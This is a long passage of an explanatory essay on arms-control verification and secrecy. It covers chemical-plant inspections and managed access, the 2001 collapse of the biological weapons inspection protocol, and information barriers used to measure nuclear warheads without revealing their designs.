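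Before inspectors enter an insecticide plant, the manager might remove the order books, log off the control-room computers and cover the unit that feeds the catalyst into the reactor. The inspectors look for things that insecticide production does not need, such as unusually heavy ventilation or equipment for filling munitions. Some clues are ambiguous. A large stock of atropine could be an antidote for people handling nerve agents, but the plant also needs it to treat workers poisoned by the insecticide.

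The main building has 40 rooms, and the host asks the inspectors to choose ten to enter. If they chose at random, they would have a 25% chance of finding illegal work that occupied one room. If it occupied three, they would have about a 59% chance of entering at least one of them. Inspectors who had noticed odd pipework could do better by choosing the rooms it led to. The host has to prepare all 40 rooms, since it does not know which ten the inspectors will choose.

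The covered unit remains a problem. The manager lifts the lower part of the cover to show that the unit's pipes connect only to the insecticide reactor, and lets the inspectors wipe the floor beside it for traces of scheduled chemicals. He also offers purchase and sales records with the customers' names hidden. They show that the plant bought 1,000 tonnes of a phosphorus compound, of which the insecticide and waste account for 985 tonnes. If the plant's meters are accurate to within 2%, the missing 15 tonnes could easily be a measuring error, but they could also have gone into weapons. The inspectors therefore need the wipe samples and their own look at the equipment as well as the records.

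This visit could reasonably satisfy the inspectors that the covered unit was harmless, and the company would keep its catalyst and customer list secret. It would not prove that the other 30 rooms were harmless, so the host would have to offer evidence about those too, perhaps by letting the inspectors look through some of the doors.

### Analysis that reports only listed chemicals

Inspectors commonly analyse samples with two linked instruments. A gas chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where its chemicals separate because they travel at different speeds. A mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the fragments. Software compares the resulting pattern with those in a reference library to identify the chemicals.

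If the software displayed everything, the chemist would see the plant's ingredients, by-products and impurities, and might be able to work out the process. Inspectors can instead set the software to search only for scheduled chemicals and related compounds, and to display only the matches. This restricted search is a software information barrier, similar in principle to the pass-or-fail instruments that weapons laboratories have built for warheads. Because the results include breakdown products, they may reveal a nerve agent that has already decayed.

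The host needs to know that the machine is not keeping the full measurement on its disk, much as Soviet officials worried about CargoScan's tapes. The host could ask to examine the software or to keep the disk at the plant. The inspectors need to know that a blank result means a clean sample and not a broken instrument. They could first test the machine on a known sample of a listed chemical. Even if the machine passed, another substance in the plant's samples might still mask the chemical they were looking for, and the inspectors would not see the interference on the screen.

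A more serious limitation is that an instrument that looks only for scheduled chemicals would miss other chemical weapons, because the treaty bans more than the schedules list. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. Chlorine is not on the schedules, though Syrian forces used it as a weapon. The schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after the poisonings in Salisbury, England. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but is not a scheduled chemical.

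A result of "present" or "absent" also omits the amount. At a pesticide plant, a trace of a Schedule 3 chemical might come from an ordinary raw material, while several tonnes might justify a closer look. Inspectors could ask the host to allow a wider search after an odd result. An honest host might well agree if it could first hide the peaks that would reveal its catalyst.

### American limits on samples and inspections

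The United States added its own protections when it put the treaty into domestic law in 1998. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act prohibits sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. It also allows the president to refuse any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must show probable cause to obtain a criminal search warrant.

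The ban on exporting samples makes some sense for companies. A sealed sample of a product or reaction mixture contains far more information than the inspectors' result, and nobody can control every later test on it once it leaves the country. The ban probably makes little difference in routine industry visits, because inspectors usually analyse samples on site, but it could matter a great deal in a serious dispute. When samples leave a site, the OPCW normally sends parts of them to at least two of its approved laboratories. If both had to be American, a government that suspected the United States would have good reason to doubt the result, and other countries could cite the American rule to justify keeping their own samples at home.

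The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend. The treaty lets a host manage access to protect national security, and it recognises constitutional limits on searches, but it still requires the host to provide access. If a host refuses altogether, the inspectors have no evidence with which to answer the accusation. No president has had to use the power against a challenge inspection, so its main effect so far has been to set a precedent for other governments.

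American companies also waited longer than many others for inspections to begin. The Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) were still only proposed rules in July 1999, more than two years after the treaty took effect.

### Inspections and leaks so far

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the Director-General's statement of March 2026. Of these, 130 were at plants making unlisted organic chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, and 21 at Schedule 1 and Schedule 3 facilities. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) pointed out that 241 a year had been normal until a few years earlier, so the plan for 2027 would restore the old level.

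Even the plan for 2026 was in doubt by March because of rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries. The OPCW's finances have since become a bigger problem. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The main reason was that the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

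The best-documented breach of confidentiality involved an internal engineering assessment rather than company secrets. In May 2019 a website published the assessment, which concerned two gas cylinders from Douma, a Syrian town where an attack in April 2018 had killed about 43 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the Director-General opened an investigation in July 2019. The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and blamed two former inspectors, who declined to take part. *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*, a news report, quoted the OPCW as calling the breaches "deliberate and premeditated". Russian and Syrian government supporters called the two men whistle-blowers, because the leaked document cast doubt on the official account of the attack.

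The episode shows that secrecy agreements cannot stop inspectors who decide that they have a good reason to break them. It is weaker evidence about industrial espionage, in which the leaker would want nobody to notice. A company that lost a process might see a rival improve without learning why. There is also little public record of real disputes before the Confidentiality Commission. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024), the OPCW's deputy head described the commission's members practising on a mock case so that they would be ready "if called upon". The scarcity of recorded disputes is only mildly reassuring, since companies cannot bring complaints themselves.

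Outsiders may now be a greater danger to company secrets than inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. According to the March 2026 statement, the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous October, along with an advanced attack that could have exposed confidential information. Rules on what inspectors may write down also help against hackers, who cannot steal information from the OPCW if it never left the plant.

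### Whether secrecy has weakened detection

As far as the public record shows, no government has requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considered using one after the Douma attack and described it as "uncharted territory". The March 2026 statement covered investigations and disputes in Syria, Ukraine and Sudan but reported no challenge inspection.

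Managed access is probably only part of the reason no government has requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser has to give the information behind it, which might expose an intelligence source. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive. If the inspection goes ahead and finds nothing, perhaps because the host used the five days before access to hide evidence, the accused government can claim that it has been cleared. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's own secret sites. Governments have had easier options. UNIDIR (2023) found that the OPCW had handled a range of compliance problems through means including informal clarification and technical assistance.

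Syria is the clearest known failure of detection. It joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme. The OPCW learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government gave it access, witnesses and tens of thousands of documents.

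Inspectors missed Syria's hidden chemical weapons programme because Assad's government gave false declarations and inspectors could not visit places they did not know about. A challenge inspection might have reached some of those places, but another government would have had to request it and identify the site. Covering equipment and restricting chemical analysis to protect company secrets in declared factories made little difference to a programme hidden elsewhere.

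Delaying an inspection can harm verification more than letting the host cover a machine, even when the host is cooperating. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the inspectors' visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that might have come from the cylinders.

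Protecting company secrets probably weakens detection a little at ordinary chemical plants, especially where inspectors test only for listed chemicals. The number of visits and the short time inspectors spend at each plant are likely to matter more. Nobody can properly measure how much secrecy weakens detection, because a violation that restricted analysis missed would not appear in the OPCW's figures. If each visit stays within the same limits, a company has no reason to object to more frequent visits on grounds of secrecy, though it would have to spend more time preparing.

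## The collapse of the biological weapons inspection protocol, 2001

American chemical companies accepted foreign inspectors under rules they had helped write. A few years later, American drug companies objected to the visits proposed in an addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, though these would have been rarer and less intrusive. In July 2001 the US government rejected the whole proposal, and the negotiations collapsed.

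### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter privately or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues recalled in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2000) that many governments at the time thought biological weapons had little military use. The United States had renounced its own in 1969 and no other country admitted to having any, so inspectors would have had no declared stocks to count. James Leonard, who negotiated the Convention for the United States, gave a further reason at a hearing in July 2001. He said that in 1970 and 1971 the negotiators had thought detecting a violation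 was impossible (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1987 members exchanged information about their biological work, but many sent incomplete returns or none. In 1992 and 1993 government experts studied 21 ways of monitoring the Convention and concluded that a combination would work best, according to Smithson's *Germ Gambits*. American officials had already said in 1991 that they knew of no way to make the Convention "effectively verifiable". They still joined the negotiations on an inspection protocol that began in 1995, hoping for a clearer view of other countries' biological work. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a draft full of disputed passages into a compromise text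 of 218 pages.

### What the draft proposed

Under Tóth's text, each country would make annual declarations about its biodefence work, its laboratories for dangerous germs, its work with listed germs and toxins, and some of its production plants. International inspectors would make "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. According to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, by three British academics who supported the draft (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), no country would receive more than seven visits a year, each by at most four inspectors for two days.

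If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, and letters and meetings did not settle the matter, inspectors could make a clarification visit. A government that suspected a violation could also request an investigation of a suspicious disease outbreak or of a site, whether or not the site had been declared. The protocol's governing council could vote to stop an investigation. The draft also borrowed managed access from the chemical treaty.

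Pearson and colleagues assumed that governments would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide and that inspectors would make random visits to 90 of them (3.6%) each year. At that rate, a government hiding weapons work at a typical declared site would have had about a 17% chance of a random visit there over five years.

### What drug companies feared

A drug company may spend years breeding or engineering a bacterium that makes large amounts of a useful substance. Anyone who takes a few living cells can grow more, whereas a chemist who steals a catalyst sample still has to work out how to make it. According to Klotz and colleagues, a 1999 bill in Congress warned that a single strain could represent much of a company's investment, and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

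Companies also wanted to protect how they grow and purify their products. A patent gives some protection but requires a company to publish its invention, so firms often keep a process secret instead. Before applying for a patent, a company also relies on secrecy to protect the product itself, and a visitor who recognised what the company was developing could help a competitor.

Klotz and colleagues included employees of Merck, Glaxo Wellcome and the main American trade body, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), as well as scientists who wanted a strong protocol. The industry employees and the scientists both supported declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about transparency and clarification visits, which PhRMA thought would put plants' secrets and reputations at risk for too little benefit. They agreed that a plant's own managers,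 rather than government officials, should decide what to show inspectors, because the managers knew which details were valuable.

An earlier exchange of visits had made American companies warier. After Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another's officials visit biological sites. In early 1994 Russian officials visited sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer. One was an Indiana plant that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians treated the plant's history as grounds for suspicion, which showed other companies how a visit could damage the reputation of an innocent plant. Leonard told Congress that the exchange "didn't work" as a way of settling doubts about Russia. The exchange was a harsher test than the draft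 protocol would have been, because the protocol would have used international staff, while the Russian visitors worked for a government that was itself under suspicion and had a motive to make counter-accusations.

The draft protocol did much to protect strains by banning sampling during transparency and clarification visits, and it let the host decide what inspectors would see on a transparency visit. Rosenberg, an American biologist who campaigned for the protocol, argued in *Allergic Reaction* that these provisions met the essential concerns the industry had expressed. The provisions did less to protect a plant's layout or capacity, which a visitor could notice without taking anything away.

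### Secrets of biodefence

Governments had their own secrets in laboratories that develop vaccines, detectors and other defences against biological attack. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the House committee that an enemy could combine two declarations that were harmless separately, one identifying a laboratory as a biodefence site and the other listing the germs it worked with. The enemy could then see which germs the United States was preparing to resist and choose a different one.

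Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft did not require any country to reveal its vulnerabilities, and that other countries with biodefence programmes accepted its terms. Spain and Australia had held practice visits at biodefence sites. But the United States had the largest programme any participant had described, so it had the most to reveal.

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the American rejection, the New York Times reported on secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. The Pentagon also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax bacteria. Russian scientists had reportedly developed such a strain, and the United States began this work after failing to get a sample from Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association's *International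 Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the purpose was to test the American vaccine.

Officials told the New York Times that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. This is better evidence of the government's motives than its public statements, which never mentioned the projects. The projects may all have been defensive, but inspectors who came across a germ bomb would have had good reason to ask whether it broke the Convention. The Nevada factory, built with ordinary commercial equipment, also gave some support to the American view that inspections would miss a small weapons plant.

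### The American case against the draft

Mahley announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July 2001. In his speech, printed in the International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), he argued that the draft was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest hosts. Both objections could be true, because inspectors might learn a great deal about an innocent plant and still be unable to tell whether another was guilty.

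Mahley began by saying that the United States alone had thousands of sites, perhaps tens of thousands, where someone could make a biological weapon, and that the list kept changing. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had told Congress that a full list would include breweries and yogurt makers. Most sites would therefore go undeclared, and a cheat could use one of them. Pearson and colleagues answered that the draft aimed to list only the most relevant sites. Canada expected to declare between 30 and 50, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. This is a good answer to the complaint that declarations would be unmanageable, but a cheat could still use an undeclared site.

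The protocol's supporters thought that forcing cheats out of declared sites would still be useful. Rosenberg cited Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If the plant had to be declared, the government would move the work somewhere secret and risk exposure by a defector or a satellite, which could lead to an investigation. Lacey thought the delay before investigators arrived would give the host enough time to clean up.

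The United States also doubted that inspectors would recognise a violation even if they reached the right building. Lacey said that a chemical arsenal requires many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one requires only pounds, which a cheat could produce in a small space. The Convention allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what the host intended. Leonard replied that the nuclear and chemical treaties also depend on intent and that inspectors manage reasonably well under both, although he admitted that biology was much harder. He pointed out that inspectors in Iraq had found far more germ-growing material than the country needed, and that Iraqi officials had attributed the excess to an extra zero on the order form.

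In *An Impractical Protocol*, Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories and former member of the American delegation, drew the opposite lesson from Iraq. Inspectors there had far more access than any ordinary treaty would give them, yet their own leaders regretted how much of the biological programme they had failed to uncover. Zelicoff also described mock inspections that the United States ran from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. After general visits, the teams were less confident than before that a law-abiding site was complying. Vaccine production looked much like weapons production until the final step of filling a weapon. Even small laboratories rarely kept a central record of their germs, so honest mistakes in declarations looked like deception.

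Other countries reported 12 trial visits, and according to Rosenberg all of them found that visits could increase confidence and still protect secrets. Governments that supported the protocol ran most of these trials, at law-abiding sites. The trials were therefore a fair test of whether a host could protect its secrets, but a poor test of whether inspectors could catch a cheat. The American result, also from law-abiding sites, suggests that visits could create false suspicion, a serious problem in a system meant to build confidence. It does not show how often inspectors would miss a real weapons programme.

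Mahley also argued that visits could harm honest hosts. A plant's capacity could show a competitor the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment could reveal how it achieved its efficiency. A company could cover or close things off, but that might make it look guilty, and a hostile government or a competitor could use this to spread an accusation. Pearson and colleagues thought these fears exaggerated, since chemical inspections had produced no such misuse. They also compared the seven visits a year with the 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration carried out. That comparison shows that the visits would have been little extra work, but it is weaker evidence about espionage, because the FDA's inspectors work for the company's own government. Mahley's speech is harder to reconcile with his own testimony to Congress in September 2000, when he said that chemical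 inspections had not sacrificed secrets and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology before any protocol took effect.

Finally, American officials argued that no amendment could fix the protocol. They had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable information, while the risk to secrets would keep growing. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they were claiming that no level of access would both satisfy the inspector and be safe for the host.

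Rosenberg found this disingenuous because many of the draft's weaknesses came from American demands. The United States had opposed sampling during visits, insisted on giving hosts more control over access, and secured exemptions for many biodefence sites. A government could sincerely want secrecy and still regret its effect on detection, so these demands do not prove the American argument wrong. But American negotiators never offered a stronger text, so the claim that no workable balance existed was largely untested.

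Supporters also argued that the protocol should be compared with what governments had without it, which was only intelligence, press reports and patchy voluntary returns. A British parliamentary committee recognised companies' concerns in July 2000 but still called for the strongest verification system that negotiators could agree. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, thought the draft would improve compliance among countries willing to comply. Whether that was worth the risk to American secrets depended mainly on how much a government valued modest evidence about countries it did not greatly suspect.

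### Why biology is harder to inspect than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares arms control across 24 military technologies using two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When they are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection is likely to reveal about matters outside the treaty.

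By the 1970s, long-range missiles were relatively easy to verify. They stood in underground silos at isolated bases, looked different from the rockets that launched civilian spacecraft, and had few uses. Satellites could observe them without revealing much else. Even at Votkinsk, where two missiles looked alike, inspectors could identify the permitted one by a 20-centimetre difference in one stage. No such measurement can distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, because both may grow the same microbe in the same kind of tank.

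Integration differs between military and civilian uses. Armed forces that have biological weapons usually give them to small, specialised units, so inspecting those units would reveal little about the rest of the military. But the civilian versions of the technology are used throughout medicine, farming and the food industry, so inspectors looking for a weapon have to enter companies that have never worked for the military. Biological inspections need more access than missile inspections and put more commercial secrets at risk.

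Governments agreed to inspect chemical plants, although chemistry has similar problems. Mahley's explanation was that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive. Pearson and colleagues disputed this, pointing out that Iraq had used different production methods and that the chemical treaty also leaves many capable plants undeclared. The difference is probably one of degree, and the best argument for it is that a biological weapon requires only small quantities of material. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether an agreement succeeds, and the negotiators in 2001 had other disagreements.

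### Export controls and politics

Iran, India and Pakistan led a group of countries that wanted Western governments to stop restricting exports of biological materials and equipment. The United States and its allies coordinated these restrictions through the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries. American officials had confidence in these controls and feared that the protocol would weaken them in return for inspections they did not trust.

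The draft mostly left export controls alone. Mahley told Congress that he could support the article on exports except for its last section, which asked a future conference to consider a ban on biological exports to countries outside the protocol. Leonard, who favoured the draft, agreed that that section should change. Negotiators could perhaps have settled this objection if it had been the only one. But Mahley worried that further talks would bring back stronger demands, and he said in Geneva that Washington could not support the text "even with changes".

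Russia caused a different problem by asking for precise definitions and for permitted quantities of germs. Zelicoff thought these would have narrowed the Convention's ban and might have helped Russia excuse past violations. Quantity limits would also have meant little, because a small permitted sample can soon grow into a large one.

Rosenberg blamed the rejection on the Bush administration's hostility to arms control treaties. Mahley denied that it was part of any general policy or that drug companies' lobbying had decided the matter (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that his administration would have embraced the protocol (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol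 Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The secret biodefence projects had begun under Clinton, so if Harris was right, an administration with the same secrets could still have accepted the draft.

Concern for company secrets probably did not decide the outcome, since PhRMA had opposed only part of the inspection system and the US government rejected the whole text. Biodefence secrecy mattered more, judging by what officials told the New York Times. Officials gave it so much weight partly because the administration expected inspections to find almost nothing. Tighter protection for secrets would have reduced the risk of exposing them, but it would not have given these officials any more reason to want inspections.

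### The talks since 2001

More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had supported Tóth's text as the basis for agreement. After Mahley's speech, most of them saw no point in continuing without the United States. The Acronym Institute reported that the European Union acknowledged the negotiators could no longer "do business as usual". The session ended on 17 August without even a procedural report, because delegations could not agree whether the report should blame the United States. In 2002 the Convention's members replaced the negotiations with annual discussions.

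They returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two modest new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. The Convention still has no inspection system. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not say what information countries would have to give the system.

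## Measuring nuclear warheads behind an information barrier

The biological negotiators had no instrument that could distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine plant. Nuclear warheads are easier to recognise, because the plutonium and uranium inside them emit radiation that passes through the casing. Each isotope, or variety of an element, emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a good detector can identify the material inside a closed container. But the full set of readings, called a spectrum, also contains clues to how much material there is, how pure it is and what surrounds it, all of which nuclear-armed states guard closely.

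Mayhew points out in *Verification Is Possible* that Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other countries in any way to acquire such weapons. A warhead's owner therefore cannot lawfully show its design to inspectors from the IAEA, or from a country without nuclear weapons, even if it wants to. The United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem by counting larger objects. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) write in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that the New START treaty counted warheads only indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carried them.

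### The Black Sea measurements

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a Soviet nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser Slava, near Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At the time, the two governments could not agree on how to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, which often look identical to conventional ones. The Soviet side told the scientists that the ship carried one nuclear missile and identified its launch tube.

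The Americans placed a germanium detector, which separates gamma rays by energy very precisely, on the tube directly above the warhead for a total of 24 minutes. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the detector recorded clear signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main explosive materials of nuclear weapons, and could probably have done so from four metres away. The Soviet team flew neutron detectors past the ship by helicopter and also found the warhead, but *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) states that these readings could not show what type of warhead it was.

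The germanium spectrum revealed details of the warhead's materials as well as its presence. It showed traces of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature, so the Soviet Union must have enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. The plutonium was about 96% plutonium-239. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the weapon by calculating the radiation that different arrangements of materials would emit. They could rule out one arrangement, but many others fitted the data. For example, the plutonium could have weighed anywhere from three to six kilograms.

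They concluded that a few measurements, each lasting less than an hour, could not reveal sensitive design details. This is convincing for a single spectrum, which many designs would have produced, but less so for a longer inspection. Thomas Cochran, one of the American scientists, suggested that the team had taken its reading in only one place because a series at different distances might have revealed details of the design. British scientists who later measured their own country's warheads found that an analyst might be able to work out design information from the raw data. An analyst who already knows how warheads are usually built also has fewer possible designs to consider.

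Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that would record only a few narrow bands of energy. This resembles the solution at Votkinsk, where the X-ray image left out most of the missile. The weapons laboratories instead chose to measure everything and keep the result behind an information barrier.

### From the detector to the coloured light

The best-documented information barrier for warheads is the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). American, Russian and IAEA experts drew up its requirements, which *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes in detail.

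The host's staff first put a closed container into a shielded chamber. A germanium detector records the container's gamma rays, which show whether plutonium is present and in what mixture of isotopes. A second instrument counts neutrons. Atoms of plutonium-240 occasionally split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons that arrive in groups indicates how much plutonium-240 the container holds. A computer can then use this amount and the isotope mixture to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

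Shielded cables carry the readings to a shielded cabinet. The computers inside have no disks, and their programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite. The secret numbers exist only in memory that is erased when the power fails. The two instruments work at the same time, so the computers don't have to store one secret result while waiting for the other. A final unit compares the results with the agreed thresholds and sends each answer out through a one-way circuit. The inspector sees a green light for yes or a red light for no.

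A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", controls the power. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

The system can also run in an open mode, for material that is not secret. Inspectors may then attach a screen and check that the lights match the raw data. A rigged machine could work correctly in open mode but show green for everything in secure mode. The designers therefore kept the security switches separate from the measuring equipment, which receives no signal indicating the mode.

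Information can also escape by routes other than the display. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) mentions power lines, radio emissions, and the film badges that visitors wear to record their radiation dose. Error messages are a risk too, because a connection that carries a control signal into the barrier might carry information out.

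The two sides also have to fix the thresholds in advance, because inspectors who could change the mass threshold and measure again could work out roughly how much plutonium a container held. If they knew only that it held less than 8 kilograms, they could test whether it held more than 4 kilograms, then more than 2 or 6, and so on. Five answers would narrow the mass to within 250 grams.

This secrecy made the early prototypes hard to repair. Langner and colleagues report that intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could have seen the cause, and that finding them took a great deal of time. They suggested a display that would show error codes only to the host. This would help with repairs, but it would also connect the host to the machine during an inspection, so the display would need its own one-way circuit.

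In *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, MacArthur advises designers to avoid collecting secret data wherever they can, since a machine cannot leak data it never recorded. The AVNG only partly follows this advice, because it temporarily holds a complete secret spectrum. Physicists later developed ways to compare warheads without recording the secret data.

### Attributes and templates

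*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) compares two kinds of test that can be run behind an information barrier. An attribute test checks whether an item has agreed properties, such as a plutonium mass above a threshold. A template test checks whether the item matches a reference measurement of another item that both sides accept as genuine. The neutron benchmarks that American inspectors took at Soviet missile bases in 1989 were a crude template, although no barrier hid them.

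An attribute test needs no reference warhead, and the machine has no secrets to store between inspections. The two sides can write the thresholds into a public agreement. But many objects other than warheads may have the same attributes. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium from a storeroom would pass a test for the right grade and mass. A host could present such lumps as dismantled warheads and keep the real warheads.

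A template is much harder to match with a fake, because the fake has to produce the same radiation as a particular type of warhead. A template can also distinguish one type from another. But if the item used to make the template was a fake, every later fake made in the same way will match it and every real warhead will fail. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. A 1997 US Department of Energy study considered partly addressing it by following each warhead from as early a point as possible, perhaps before it reached the dismantlement plant. A host would then have to place its fakes among weapons in military service.

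The template is itself a secret measurement, so between visits it has to be kept somewhere the inspectors cannot read it and the host cannot replace it. It also goes out of date, because one plutonium isotope gradually decays into americium, which emits its own gamma rays. Measurements of a twenty-year-old warhead therefore differ slightly from those of a new one.

Norwegian scientists who reviewed British work on the subject described two ways a host might cheat. It might remove some of the nuclear material from a real warhead beforehand, or build an object that mimics one. Attribute tests give little protection against removal if the thresholds are low. A template test should catch a large removal, but it must tolerate small differences between genuine warheads, so a host could remove a little material undetected.

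### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working together on how the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Much of it was still in the form of warhead parts. According to Cliff and colleagues, the three parties considered four options. The least ambitious was to wait until the owners had turned the plutonium into forms that revealed no secrets, which would have been slow and expensive. The most ambitious was to start monitoring when the military removed a warhead from its missile. The parties agreed to accept plutonium in secret forms without trying to prove that it came from warheads.

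This choice made the attribute approach much more suitable. If the aim is to keep plutonium out of weapons permanently, plutonium from a storeroom is worth locking up too. The three parties agreed on three attributes. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, which indicates weapons grade, and the mass had to exceed a minimum set for each facility. They did no comparable work on uranium.

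American laboratories built a first prototype, partly as a collection of ideas for discussion, and showed it at Los Alamos in June 1999. One of its computers ran Windows and another ran the older and simpler MS-DOS (White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*). Nobody had approved the prototype for use on secret items. The experts then wrote the requirements for the AVNG, which Russian engineers later built.

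The parties also discussed how many stored containers to check. They used a working assumption, never formally adopted, that the loss of about 1% of the stock could signal a strategically important change. If a store held 1,000 containers and the host had emptied ten of them, inspectors choosing at random would need to measure about 258 to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If each measurement took an hour, one machine would have to run day and night for nearly eleven days.

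### The demonstration of August 2000

In a separate project, American laboratories built a larger system that tested six attributes. On 16 August 2000 they used it at Los Alamos to measure the plutonium core, or pit, of a nuclear weapon in front of Russian officials. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the test confirmed the declared characteristics and released no secret information.

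The Americans began in open mode with two unclassified samples, so the Russians could see how the machine handled material that did not fit the description of a pit. One was a lopsided arrangement of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 for weapons grade, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The Americans then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide to be measured again in secure mode, to check that the lights showed the same results as before. The Americans also showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down. The Russians could examine the equipment closely only after that.

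The table shows how an imaginary container would fare. The tests are those of 2000, and the readings are invented.

| Question | Test | Reading inside the barrier | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is plutonium present? | Its gamma rays exceed the background by five standard deviations | Nine standard deviations | Green |
| Is it weapons grade? | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | 0.06 | Green |
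| Is there enough? | At least 500 grams | 2,120 grams | Green |
| Is it old? | Chemically separated before 1 January 1997 | 1985 | Green |
| Is it free of oxide? | Fails only if two signs of oxide both appear | One sign | Green |
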